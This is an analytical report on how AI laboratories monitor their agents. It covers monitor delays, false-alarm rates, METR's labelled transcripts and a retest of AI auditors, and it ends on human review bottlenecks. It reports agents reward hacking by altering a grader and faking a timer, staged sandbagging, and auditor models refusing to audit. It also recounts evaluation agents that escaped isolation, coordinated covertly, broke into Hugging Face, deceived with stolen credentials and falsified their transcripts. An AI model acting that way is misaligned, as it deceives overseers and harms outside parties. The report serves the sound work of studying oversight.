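Minutes are a poor unit for comparing the delay of a check with the speed of research. It is more useful to count what an agent can do before the check takes effect:

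**actions before the check = actions per hour × delay in hours**

Anthropic's August figures suggest that each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds, or 45 an hour. The table starts with a rounder figure of 40 actions an hour and then increases the agent's speed tenfold.

| Delay | Actions at 40 an hour | Actions at 400 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the monitor checks first | 0 | 0 |
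| 3 minutes | 2 | 20 |
| 18 minutes | 12 | 120 |
| 30 minutes | 20 | 200 |
| 63 hours | 2,520 | 25,200 |

With a delay of 30 minutes, the faster agent takes 200 actions before the check arrives, instead of 20. Across 30,000 such agents, the number of unchecked actions at any moment rises from 600,000 to 6 million, even though the monitoring is as fast as before and still covers every agent. To get back to 20 actions per agent, the laboratory has to cut the delay to three minutes.

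The 18-minute delay comes from an incident at OpenAI in September 2026, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The 63-hour delay is how long an alert could wait, from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday, if people receive alerts only in business hours.

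When a monitor checks an agent only at the end of each turn, longer turns delay the check. An agent that takes 40 actions an hour would take 160 in a four-hour turn before being checked. Checking every 30 minutes would reduce that to 20, but the number would rise again as agents got faster. Checking after every 20 actions would avoid this, at least until the monitor couldn't read actions as fast as the agent took them.

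Some actions matter far more than others, so the count is only a rough guide to harm. OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its new monitors, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. The real agents breached Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours later, so people would have had plenty of time to step in. Agents working ten times as fast might have breached the systems in about three hours. At 60 times the speed, the breach would have begun after about half an hour, just as the alert arrived. OpenAI ran this test itself, and no outsider has published a confirmation of the result.

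An alert doesn't stop an agent by itself, so the delay has to include the time until somebody acts. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) considers a shutdown command that comes only after the agent has produced something harmful. The warning may have waited in a queue or got lost. Or the right person may have received it but the company took too long to decide, a delay that faster monitors would not shorten.

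Tools for stopping agents quickly would shorten the last part of the delay. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists one such tool, Control Room, which the company introduced in November 2026 to track and stop AI workloads.

Delays outside these tests have been much longer than 18 minutes. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. According to Diario TI, which cites The Hacker News, one of Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and the company discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September. Reporting only an average delay can hide cases like this, so laboratories should report their longest delays separately.

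### Problems that arise when every part works

Carlucci and colleagues, including researchers from the University of Oxford and the risk-management organisation SaferAI, looked for dangers in how monitors, reviewers and company rules affect one another. They took three analysis methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and applied them to an imaginary AI laboratory based on public documents. One of the methods, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, examines how ordinary variation in people's and machines' work can combine to produce a dangerous result even when no part has failed.

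**Late risk scores.** An offline monitor reads a coding session after it ends, so its score may arrive after the laboratory has merged the agent's code into the shared codebase. The decision to merge then rests on the code, the agent's explanation, the developer's approval and fixed rules. Carlucci and colleagues took the monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI to be offline, and Anthropic's online monitor has since reduced the delay for single actions. But checking that a command is safe to run doesn't establish that the finished code is sound. If agents build on merged code every few minutes, a warning half an hour later may require undoing several layers of work.

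**Monitors lag behind new models.** When a laboratory upgrades its agents, their behaviour changes immediately, but the monitors stay tuned to the previous model until someone updates them. Faster progress makes this worse. If updating and testing the monitors takes three weeks and a new model arrives every three months, the monitors are out of date almost a quarter of the time. If a new model arrives every month, they are out of date about 70% of the time. A laboratory can avoid the gap by holding the new model back until its monitors are ready, but this delays the research.

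Human reviewers usually read an agent's code together with the agent's explanation of what the code does and why. Carlucci and colleagues expect even careful reviewers to confirm the agent's stated intention instead of judging the code independently, so giving them more time would not solve the problem. A laboratory could test for this by having some reviewers read the code before the explanation and comparing how many faults each group finds.

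Tests can also have the same blind spots as the agents. Agents add code, tests and documentation to the codebase, then consult it for their next task. Over months, the tests come to reflect what agents consider worth testing. If the agents consistently overlook one kind of error, their tests will probably miss it too, and a passing result is weak evidence that the error is absent. People or an unrelated model therefore need to write some of the tests.

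The analysis also describes a slower danger, in which several safeguards weaken together for the same reasons. Staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything real, and leave review requirements unchanged as the volume of code grows. Each decision may be sensible, but a rule meant to detect rare sabotage would probably catch nothing for a long time, so finding nothing is weak grounds for removing it.

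Public documents also do not make clear who would act on a warning. Carlucci and colleagues found that the documents name a role with authority to expand the use of a model before an audit, but none with authority to reduce it, and no one responsible for pausing or restricting a model. Such people may exist inside the companies, but outsiders cannot tell, and an unclear chain of responsibility can make a decision take too long.

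The study identifies possible problems but does not show how often they occur. It is based on descriptions of how laboratories are supposed to operate, and it used language models to help suggest candidate patterns. The resonance method also assumes that everyone involved is doing their best, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately works against its overseers. The findings are still specific enough for a laboratory to check against its own records. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the time from alert to intervention, the amount of agent-written code relative to reviewers' capacity, and the number and age of exceptions. They propose publishing aggregated figures and giving an auditor the full data.

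### What a coverage figure leaves out

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) lists six claims that a laboratory should be able to support about its monitoring, starting with coverage. A monitor can have complete coverage without understanding any of the transcripts it reads. The next two claims are that the monitors would detect agents operating outside the company's control and that the monitors deserve trust.

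Even a correct flag may never reach a person. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag simulated attacks, but not how often those cases pass the later filters and reach human review. If, for example, a monitor flags 90% of attacks and the later filters keep 60% of those, people see only 54% of the attacks. GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge the overall effectiveness of offline monitoring at either Anthropic or OpenAI from what the companies have published.

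The percentage also depends on which systems the laboratory counts. OpenAI could report nearly complete coverage of its coding traffic while its monitors were off in the evaluations where the Hugging Face incident began. A coverage figure is hard to interpret without a list of every place where agents run, including test environments and systems that only a few teams use. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic wants companies to disclose how much agent activity they monitor, how long review takes and how often monitors flag something. Gaps would be much harder to hide behind a good average if companies reported these figures separately for each system and listed unmonitored systems as having zero coverage.

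## Measuring what AI monitors catch and miss

Researchers measure how much a monitor recognises in what it reads by testing it on transcripts for which they already know the right answer.

### How a test works

People read a set of transcripts and label each one as bad or harmless. The monitor reads the same transcripts without the labels and gives each a suspicion score, for example from 0 to 10. The laboratory then picks a threshold and flags every transcript that scores at or above it.

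The detection rate is the share of bad transcripts that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. In a hypothetical test with 100 bad transcripts and 1,000 harmless ones, a monitor with a threshold of 8 might catch 70 of the bad ones and wrongly flag 10 of the harmless ones. With a threshold of 5, it might catch 87 and wrongly flag 50.

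Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance across all thresholds in one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen bad transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. The AUROC is useful for comparing monitors, but it includes thresholds that produce far more false alarms than any laboratory could handle.

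### METR's labelled transcripts

METR's *MALT* (2025), short for Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts, describes a public dataset for testing AI monitors. METR collected 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research problems. Its staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of them, of which 1,014 were harmless and 1,676 contained concerning behaviour. METR measured its monitors only on the reviewed transcripts because it estimates that about 6% of the labels on the rest are wrong.

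The tests focus on reward hacking and sandbagging. In one example of reward hacking, an agent had to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. It skipped the training and presented the original model as the result. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming or sabotaging the work, for instance to make a model look less capable than it is.

METR found 103 natural examples of reward hacking by looking for unusual scores, searching for keywords such as "cheating" and using some automated classification. People then checked each case. Cheating that produced no unusual score or telling word would probably be missing from the dataset, and therefore from the detection rate.

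Severe sandbagging never turned up naturally, so METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, refuse them on a pretext or imitate a weaker model, without giving itself away in its code or answers. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, which would have made the sandbagging trivial for the monitor to detect. METR therefore had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, rewrite those passages. "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task", and the rest of the reasoning stayed the same.

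The monitors were ordinary language models given a written instruction. Each read a transcript in pieces and returned a score with a reason. Every piece included the transcript's first five messages as a reminder of the task. The best AUROC was 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-alarm rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging.

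Some of the missed cases were obvious. In one, an agent whose task was to speed up a program instead changed the clock so that the program appeared to run 1,000 times faster. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the transcript a score of 0, with the false explanation that the agent had made legitimate improvements without interfering with any timers.

The monitors also almost always gave scores of 0 or 10, although GPT-5 did better than the others. This matters most when there are many flags, since a laboratory with thousands of transcripts scored 10 can't use the score to decide which a person should read first.

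Hiding the agent's reasoning barely affected detection of reward hacking, probably because cheating usually appears in the code, but it made sandbagging harder to detect. An agent can decide to fail and then submit a plausible wrong answer, leaving its reasoning as the only sign of intent. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, in Science News, likewise reports new research in which monitoring can falter when the reasoning is the main clue. In METR's tests, making the reasoning shorter, vaguer or multilingual had little effect, but those edits kept its basic content.

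METR warns that its results may overstate how well the monitors perform, because the staged sandbagging is often blatant and capable agents might hide their intentions better. A model that quietly imitates a weaker one might leave nothing suspicious in any single transcript. Detecting it would then require comparing its results across many tasks.

### The retest with newer models

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the tests a year later with GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano from METR's study, plus three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

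Every auditor caught a case in which OpenAI's o3, tasked with building a system to solve programming problems, altered the function that graded its answers so that every answer would pass. o3 also wrote in its reasoning that the scorer would now treat every submission as correct. The auditors missed some trickier cases.

Newer models don't fully explain the better result on reward hacking, because GPT-5's score also rose. GPT-5 was already the best monitor in METR's study, with a detection rate of 87% at the 5% setting, and OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a rate of 98% in the retest. The transcripts may have differed, since METR published only about two-thirds of its collection. Because the same model gained 11 percentage points between two versions of much the same test, a laboratory should be cautious about reading a similar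 gain as progress.

Detection of sandbagging barely improved, from 78% to about 80%. Some of the remaining cases may contain too little evidence for any reader to detect it. The staged examples are also weak evidence of how a model would sandbag of its own accord.

Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, produced no results because they refused to audit the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that the models would have complied with a different instruction, but kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. A laboratory that upgrades its monitors could run into the same problem. If its software counts refused transcripts as reviewed, reported coverage stays at 100% while actual coverage falls.

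Neither test provides much evidence about sabotage hidden in the research itself. In Redwood Research's *Research sabotage in ML codebases*, researchers built sabotaged versions of nine machine-learning projects and asked frontier models, and people helped by models, to identify them. Neither group did so reliably. One of the projects had studied whether training can pass one model's preferences on to another. The saboteur changed which animal preferences the experiment tested and cut the training data from 10,000 examples to 1,000, and the effect disappeared. A reviewer could easily mistake both changes for ordinary design choices.

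### Why most alarms can be false

The earlier example of ten harmful actions in a million showed that false alarms can far outnumber real detections when the base rate, the share of all cases that are bad, is low. The next example is also illustrative, but uses rates like those in the retest. It assumes 100 million transcripts a week, of which 1 in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor with a 98% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate.

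| | Bad | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,800 | 4,999,500 | 5,009,300 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 94,990,500 | 94,990,700 |
| Total | 10,000 | 99,990,000 | 100,000,000 |

Of about 5 million flags, 9,800 (0.2%) mark real cases, so a reviewer who picked flagged transcripts at random would read about 500 to find each one.

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

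**share of flags that are real = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))**

The same monitor looks much better in a test because test sets contain so many bad transcripts. On METR's 103 examples of reward hacking and 1,014 harmless transcripts, an 87% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate give about 90 real catches and 51 false alarms, so nearly two-thirds of the flags are real. In its account of the retest, OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. With a 98% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, about 3% of all transcripts would have to be bad to produce that ratio.

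The next table keeps the detection rate at 98% and lowers the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a week | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 million | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1 million | 1% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 49% |

For about half of the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate has to be roughly as low as the base rate, or 500 times lower than in the published tests. The table also keeps the detection rate at 98%, which is optimistic.

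Anthropic's offline monitor flags one or two transcripts per thousand, so its false-alarm rate cannot be much above 0.2%. Detection rates measured at a 5% false-alarm rate are weak evidence of how much a monitor catches at such a strict setting.

Test sets of this size are also too small to establish very low false-alarm rates. One false alarm among 1,014 harmless transcripts is a rate of about 0.1%. Even if a monitor raised none, its true rate could be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 transcripts that people had confirmed as harmless, with no false alarms. The transcripts would also have to resemble the laboratory's own work, since a monitor may react differently to unfamiliar code.

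### Estimating how common misbehaviour is

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case of misbehaviour, but can be extremely useful for measuring how often it happens. Researchers can correct an estimate of that rate for false alarms without knowing which alarms are false.

If the monitor flags a share *q* of all transcripts, rearranging the terms gives:

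***b* = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)**

If agents cheat in 5% of transcripts, the monitor in the example would flag 9.65% of all transcripts, and about half of those flags would be wrong. The laboratory can still estimate how common cheating is. It subtracts the monitor's 5% false-positive rate from 9.65%, then divides by 93%, the difference between the monitor's detection rate and its false-positive rate. The result is 5%, the actual rate of cheating, though the laboratory can't yet tell which flagged agents cheated.

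The correction becomes unreliable when misbehaviour is rare. If 1 in 10,000 transcripts is bad and the laboratory assumes a false-alarm rate *f* of 5% when it is really 5.1%, the formula gives an estimate nearly twelve times too high, because the error in *f* is ten times the true rate of bad transcripts.

For rare behaviour, it is better to have people read a random sample of the flagged transcripts. In the example, they would expect to find about ten real cases in 5,000 flagged transcripts, which suggests about 10,000 among all the flags, with a plausible range from 5,000 to 18,000. If they read 5,000 transcripts chosen at random from the whole week's work, they would expect to find half a case. The monitor has made their reading about 20 times as productive and allowed a usable estimate, but they have seen only ten of the 10,000 bad transcripts.

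*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* uses automated detection to estimate how often coding agents are misaligned in real work. It covers 8,600 transcripts, including some from a public dataset called SWE-chat. Using real work avoids the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. But a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 transcripts would probably appear at most once in a sample this size.

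Every such estimate also leaves out whatever the monitor cannot detect. If the monitor misses a whole class of sabotage, reading more flagged transcripts won't correct the estimate, so reviewers also need to read some unflagged ones.

A fall in detected violations is also hard to interpret because it may partly reflect better concealment. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* reports on an economic model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden in which a laboratory audits agents that can break a rule and put effort into hiding it. In the model, more frequent audits deter some violations but give agents that still break the rules more reason to hide what they did. Even infrequent random audits can deter every agent if evidence survives attempts to hide it, agents don't learn in advance which actions the laboratory will audit, and penalties are strong enough.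 Gans and Holden derived these results from assumptions about incentives, and nobody has yet tested them on a laboratory's agents.

### What another automated layer can repair

How much a laboratory gains by escalating flags to another monitor depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. In the illustrative example, suppose the later monitor keeps 90% of the real cases it receives. The table compares a later monitor that rejects 99% of the false alarms with one that rejects only 80% because it is often misled by the same things as the earlier monitor.

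| Arrangement | Real cases left | False alarms left | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9,800 | 5 million | 0.2% |
| Later monitor rejects 99% of false alarms | 8,820 | 50,000 | 15% |
| Later monitor rejects 80% of false alarms | 8,820 | 1 million | 0.9% |

The stronger filter reduces the number of flagged transcripts from an impossible load to one that a further automated stage could plausibly finish reviewing. To work out which row describes its own system, a laboratory has to test the later monitor on the earlier one's false alarms, because testing each monitor separately on ordinary harmless transcripts can't show this.

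Both arrangements also lose 980 real cases, which lowers the overall detection rate from 98% to 88%. The 200 cases that the earlier monitor missed never reach the later one, which can only remove flags.

To find missed cases, a different monitor has to read the unflagged transcripts too. If it had the same rates and its errors were independent, it would find 196 of the 200 missed cases, but it would also nearly double the number of false alarms. If both monitors had the same blind spot, the laboratory would still have to review all the extra alarms but would find few of the missed cases. Using models from different makers, or giving one monitor the agent's reasoning and the other only its actions, makes shared blind spots less likely.

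### The Hugging Face investigation

The largest real-world case of AI reading other agents' records followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The agents came from an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which they had to break into test software through one specified flaw. An estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible to complete this way, which the designers had not intended. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer.

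OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. On 8 July, one of them found it could leave messages on an internal server that agents used to download software. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

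Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

An earlier warning came on 4 July, when agents used the same internal server so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. It replaced the server, which erased an earlier set of messages between agents, and approved new experiments on 7 July. New agents found a way to communicate again within about a day.

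Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading records. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many several million tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the message board, mostly fragments of files. They used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search the material and pick out passages for people to read.

OpenAI raised the team's limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then 400 million. METR estimates that the team used about $400,000 of API credits (prepaid access to the model), or roughly $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided free. At the same price, examining the 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's monitor flags each week would cost about $30 million a week. Most of those transcripts are probably much shorter and would cost less, but an investigation this thorough clearly costs more than a quick automated reading.

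OpenAI's cybersecurity filters also interfered with the model's work until the company gave the team a version without them. Like the refusals in Hall and Thompson's retest, this is a problem to solve before an incident, because the records that most need reading are likely to contain material that a safety filter blocks.

The investigators also started with incomplete records. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and its later check suggested that they contained only about 30% of the relevant agent activity. A simple search for transcripts that mentioned the message board produced a far more complete set, which METR believes covers the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. METR revised its report substantially after each new batch.

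METR says its analysis agents were often unreliable. One left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. People took some time to notice both errors. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check, and METR expects that other errors remain.

GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, but the analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it made the judgement worse by suggesting that the earlier account might have been too harsh, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

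The investigators could not rule out deliberate deception either. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did the analysis. METR noticed no lies but doubts it would have detected them. It also thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, though nobody could have done a similar investigation by hand in the time available.

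**Tampering with the record.** Agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. They found ways to make a transcript show a command or result that differed from the real one, and about 7% of transcripts contained such falsified passages. All the falsified passages METR found were small, obvious tests of the method. METR saw no agent succeed in rewriting earlier entries, but could not rule this out.

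A monitor's detection rate on unaltered transcripts does not apply to altered ones. A laboratory therefore needs records that its agents cannot change, which is also a condition in Gans and Holden's model. Inc. Russia reports that Simon Willison, a technology blogger who has followed these incidents, prefers detailed network logs and conventional analysis to AI monitors. Such logs can contradict a transcript, though they don't contain the agent's reasons.

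**How far the case applies to AI research.** The agents had been instructed to attack software as part of a cyber evaluation, and many faced tasks they could not complete honestly. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally restrict cyberattacks. The incident therefore can't be used to estimate how often research agents misbehave. Nor can it be used to estimate how often live monitoring detects misbehavior, because OpenAI had not turned on its misalignment monitors.

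But large groups of research agents also work in parallel, share servers and try to improve automatic scores. The investigation shows that reconstructing what such a group did can take a lot of reading, and that a plan can be spread over hundreds of transcripts, so a monitor reading any one of them would see only a fragment.

### Catching mistakes in code

Anthropic now uses Claude to review proposed changes to its code before they take effect. The company studied past incidents on claude.ai, its public chat service, and found that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the underlying bugs before they reached users.

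A detection rate of one-third is more impressive than it might sound, because the study looked only at bugs that had already got past the company's engineers and caused an incident. It left out easier mistakes that somebody caught earlier. Two-thirds of the bugs would still have got through, and Anthropic's account gives no false-alarm rate. A reviewer that also objected to half of all sound changes would be much less useful than one that rarely did, even if both caught the same third.

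Anthropic presents these as mistakes its engineers missed, but Claude now writes more than 80% of the code the company merges. The result may not carry over to that code if Claude, as a reviewer, tends to overlook the kinds of errors it makes as an author. Repeating the study on incidents caused by Claude's own code would show whether the proportion falls.

### Whether a model judges its maker's models fairly

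Anthropic uses Claude to monitor Claude, and OpenAI's models read the records of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face investigation. A model might go easier on another model from the same company, a tendency known as self-preference. Hall and Thompson ask whether this happens but have not yet answered the question.

METR's dataset is poorly suited to testing whether monitors favour agents from their own company. All of the staged sandbagging comes from one Claude model, so there are no comparable cases from another company's model. Favouritism could explain why Claude-based monitors did rather badly in METR's tests, but METR suspects the cause was its use of the same instruction for every monitor. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour in the Hugging Face investigation is equally ambiguous, because a model that adopts the viewpoint of whatever transcript it reads would be too lenient towards any company's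 agents.

Testing whether an AI auditor misses more misbehaviour by its own company's models requires auditors and agents from at least two companies. Suppose company A's auditor catches 80% of the misbehaviour by A's agents and 90% of the misbehaviour by B's. A's agents may be better at hiding it. If B's auditor also catches 10 points less of the misbehaviour by A's agents, that is the likely explanation. If B's auditor catches both equally well, A's auditor is probably worse at detecting misbehaviour by its own company's models. Testers should also hide the agents' names in some trials to find out whether the auditor reacts to the name or to a familiar style of reasoning.

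Some evidence suggests that a model can help expose others from the same company. Anthropic had a person work with an automated auditing agent to examine five models. They identified all three that were overtly trying to commit sabotage and did not flag either of the two harmless ones. However, the test covered only five models and relied partly on a person, and Anthropic limits its conclusion to overt sabotage.

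Companies can also exchange auditors. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for tendencies such as helping with misuse and undermining oversight. In their report on Anthropic's half of the exercise, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Internal research transcripts are harder to share than public models because they contain a company's most valuable secrets. A laboratory could instead run a competitor's model on its own computers under a licence that keeps the transcripts private, or use an openly available model, if one is capable enough to follow the work.

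## Finding where human review sets the limit

Monitors can take over much of the reading, but people still approve code, choose experiments and judge what the results mean. People don't do this work any faster when agents speed up, so wherever research has to wait for a person, further gains in the agents' speed make less and less difference.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the overall speed-up of a process when only part of it gets faster:

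***S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)**

Here *p* is the share of the original time taken by the part that gets faster, *s* is how many times faster that part becomes, and *S* is how many times faster the whole process becomes.

Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, one of which goes to human review, such as checking code or having an expert read an AI-written paper. If everything else becomes 50 times faster, the other nine days shrink to 0.18 and the cycle takes 1.18 days, making it about 8.5 times faster. Even if everything else took no time, the review would still take a day, so the cycle could never become more than ten times faster.

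| Speed-up of everything except review | Speed-up of the whole cycle | Share of the cycle spent on review |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10% |
| 5 times | 3.6 times | 36% |
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 53% |
| 50 times | 8.5 times | 85% |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 99% |

The pressure to cut review grows as the agents get faster. Dropping the review would make research only 11% faster in the original cycle, but more than six times faster after the 50-fold speed-up.

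The formula applies when people review each cycle before the next one starts. A laboratory can instead let agents start the next experiment while people review the last one, at the risk of building on a mistake. The limit is then the number of reviews people can finish in a week.

### When work arrives faster than people can review it

To find out whether it has enough reviewers, a laboratory needs to know how many items arrive, how long a careful review takes, and how many hours reviewers have. Suppose agents propose 2,000 code changes a week and a careful review takes 30 minutes. The laboratory then needs 1,000 hours of review a week, but has only 400 if 40 engineers can each spare ten hours.

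One of three things then happens, or some mixture of them:

- The backlog grows. Reviewers finish 800 changes a week and 1,200 pile up. After ten weeks the backlog is 12,000 changes, which would take 15 weeks to clear even if no new ones arrived.
- Each review shrinks, from 30 minutes to 12.
- The laboratory drops human review for 60% of the changes.

A growing backlog is easy to see because people complain about the wait. Shortening or skipping reviews removes the delay, so a laboratory that tracks only delay may conclude that it has solved the problem.

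Delays also become long while reviewers still have spare time. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and irregular arrivals, the average time in hours from submission to approval is 1 / (reviews possible per hour − arrivals per hour). If a reviewer can handle two changes an hour and receives 1.8, the average time from submission to approval is five working hours. At 1.98 an hour, it is 50 hours.

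### The brake or the monitors

A laboratory that is short of reviewers has to decide whether research waits for them. If a person must approve every result, oversight keeps pace because research slows to the reviewers' speed, and the laboratory gives up much of the speed it gained from automation. If results don't need human approval, reviewers no longer slow the research, but oversight depends entirely on the monitors, and problems they miss can go undetected.

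*the final bottleneck*, a software developer's blog post from February 2026, describes much the same choice. Developers can limit how much new code comes in until they can handle it, or give in and let machines review what other machines write. The post also points out that if machines cannot be accountable, people still need to understand what the machines produce.

A laboratory can also have people review only some results. If they review one in ten in the earlier example, review takes an average of 0.1 days per cycle and research becomes about 36 times faster, compared with 8.5 times with full review. But the other nine results then depend entirely on automated checks, so the laboratory can't cite human approval as a safeguard for them.

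The claim that speed is harmless because checking is automated depends on the automated monitors. Human approval therefore supports the claim only where people can approve carefully without delaying the work. A company may never openly choose between careful approval and speed. It can keep requiring a person to approve everything while the approvals become quicker and less careful.

### Anthropic's shortage of attention

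In June 2026, Anthropic reported that human code review had become a new bottleneck, which it attributed to Amdahl's law. With Claude writing most of the code, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If an engineer spent five hours a week reviewing colleagues' code in 2024, reviewing eight times as much with the same care would take 40 hours a week.

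Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. In March it polled 130 employees in its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with a new Claude model, Mythos Preview, as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspects the real gain was somewhat smaller. For review, however, the number of lines may matter more than their value, because somebody also has to read the code that adds little.

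Staff also correct Claude, redirect it or take over from it less often than they did a year earlier. Anthropic treats this as evidence that Claude's code works, but staff would also intervene less if they had stopped reading the code closely.

Anthropic's October 2026 study of its own workforce found that agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for people. The study drew on employment records, data on AI use, surveys and interviews with 17 employees. By August, the agents that employees directed were working about six hours for every human hour. In research departments the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, the researchers assumed a 40-hour week for people, and for agents they added up the running time of every agent and its subagents,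 leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes. The ratio therefore measures activity, and doesn't mean that agents did six times as much useful work.

Agents spend so much of an interactive session waiting for people that, by Amdahl's law, even agents that worked instantly would make the session only 1.25 times faster. Employees can get around this limit by running more sessions at once or by using autonomous agents that don't wait. The waiting is also poor evidence of careful review, because the person may be in a meeting rather than studying the agent's code. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that meeting time rose by 16% in a year among technical staff who don't manage others. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

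The study also estimated that employees in engineering and research would need 424 hours a week to read everything their interactive sessions produce, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Hochstein explains that the estimate assumes 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which Lermen also assumed. Somebody who read for ten hours a week would get through about 2% of the output.

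Choosing the right 2% is hard because the agents do little to distinguish urgent requests from trivial ones. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. Employees have responded by automating more of the management. The share of sessions devoted to managing agents had more than doubled by spring 2026 and was highest in infrastructure, at 29%. Some employees have built agents that sort other agents' requests, or have one agent review another's output. These tools save employees' attention by giving part of the supervision to AI, which makes the company rely more on monitors.

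### A software company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence of what happens to review comes from outside the AI laboratories. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. The data cover 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to shared code, which someone normally reviews before the company merges it.

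In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. AI probably doesn't explain the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, using developers whose AI use had not changed to account for company-wide trends. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

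The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of pull requests.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, with the starting number as 100 | 100 | 310 |
| People acting as reviewers, with the starting number as 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |

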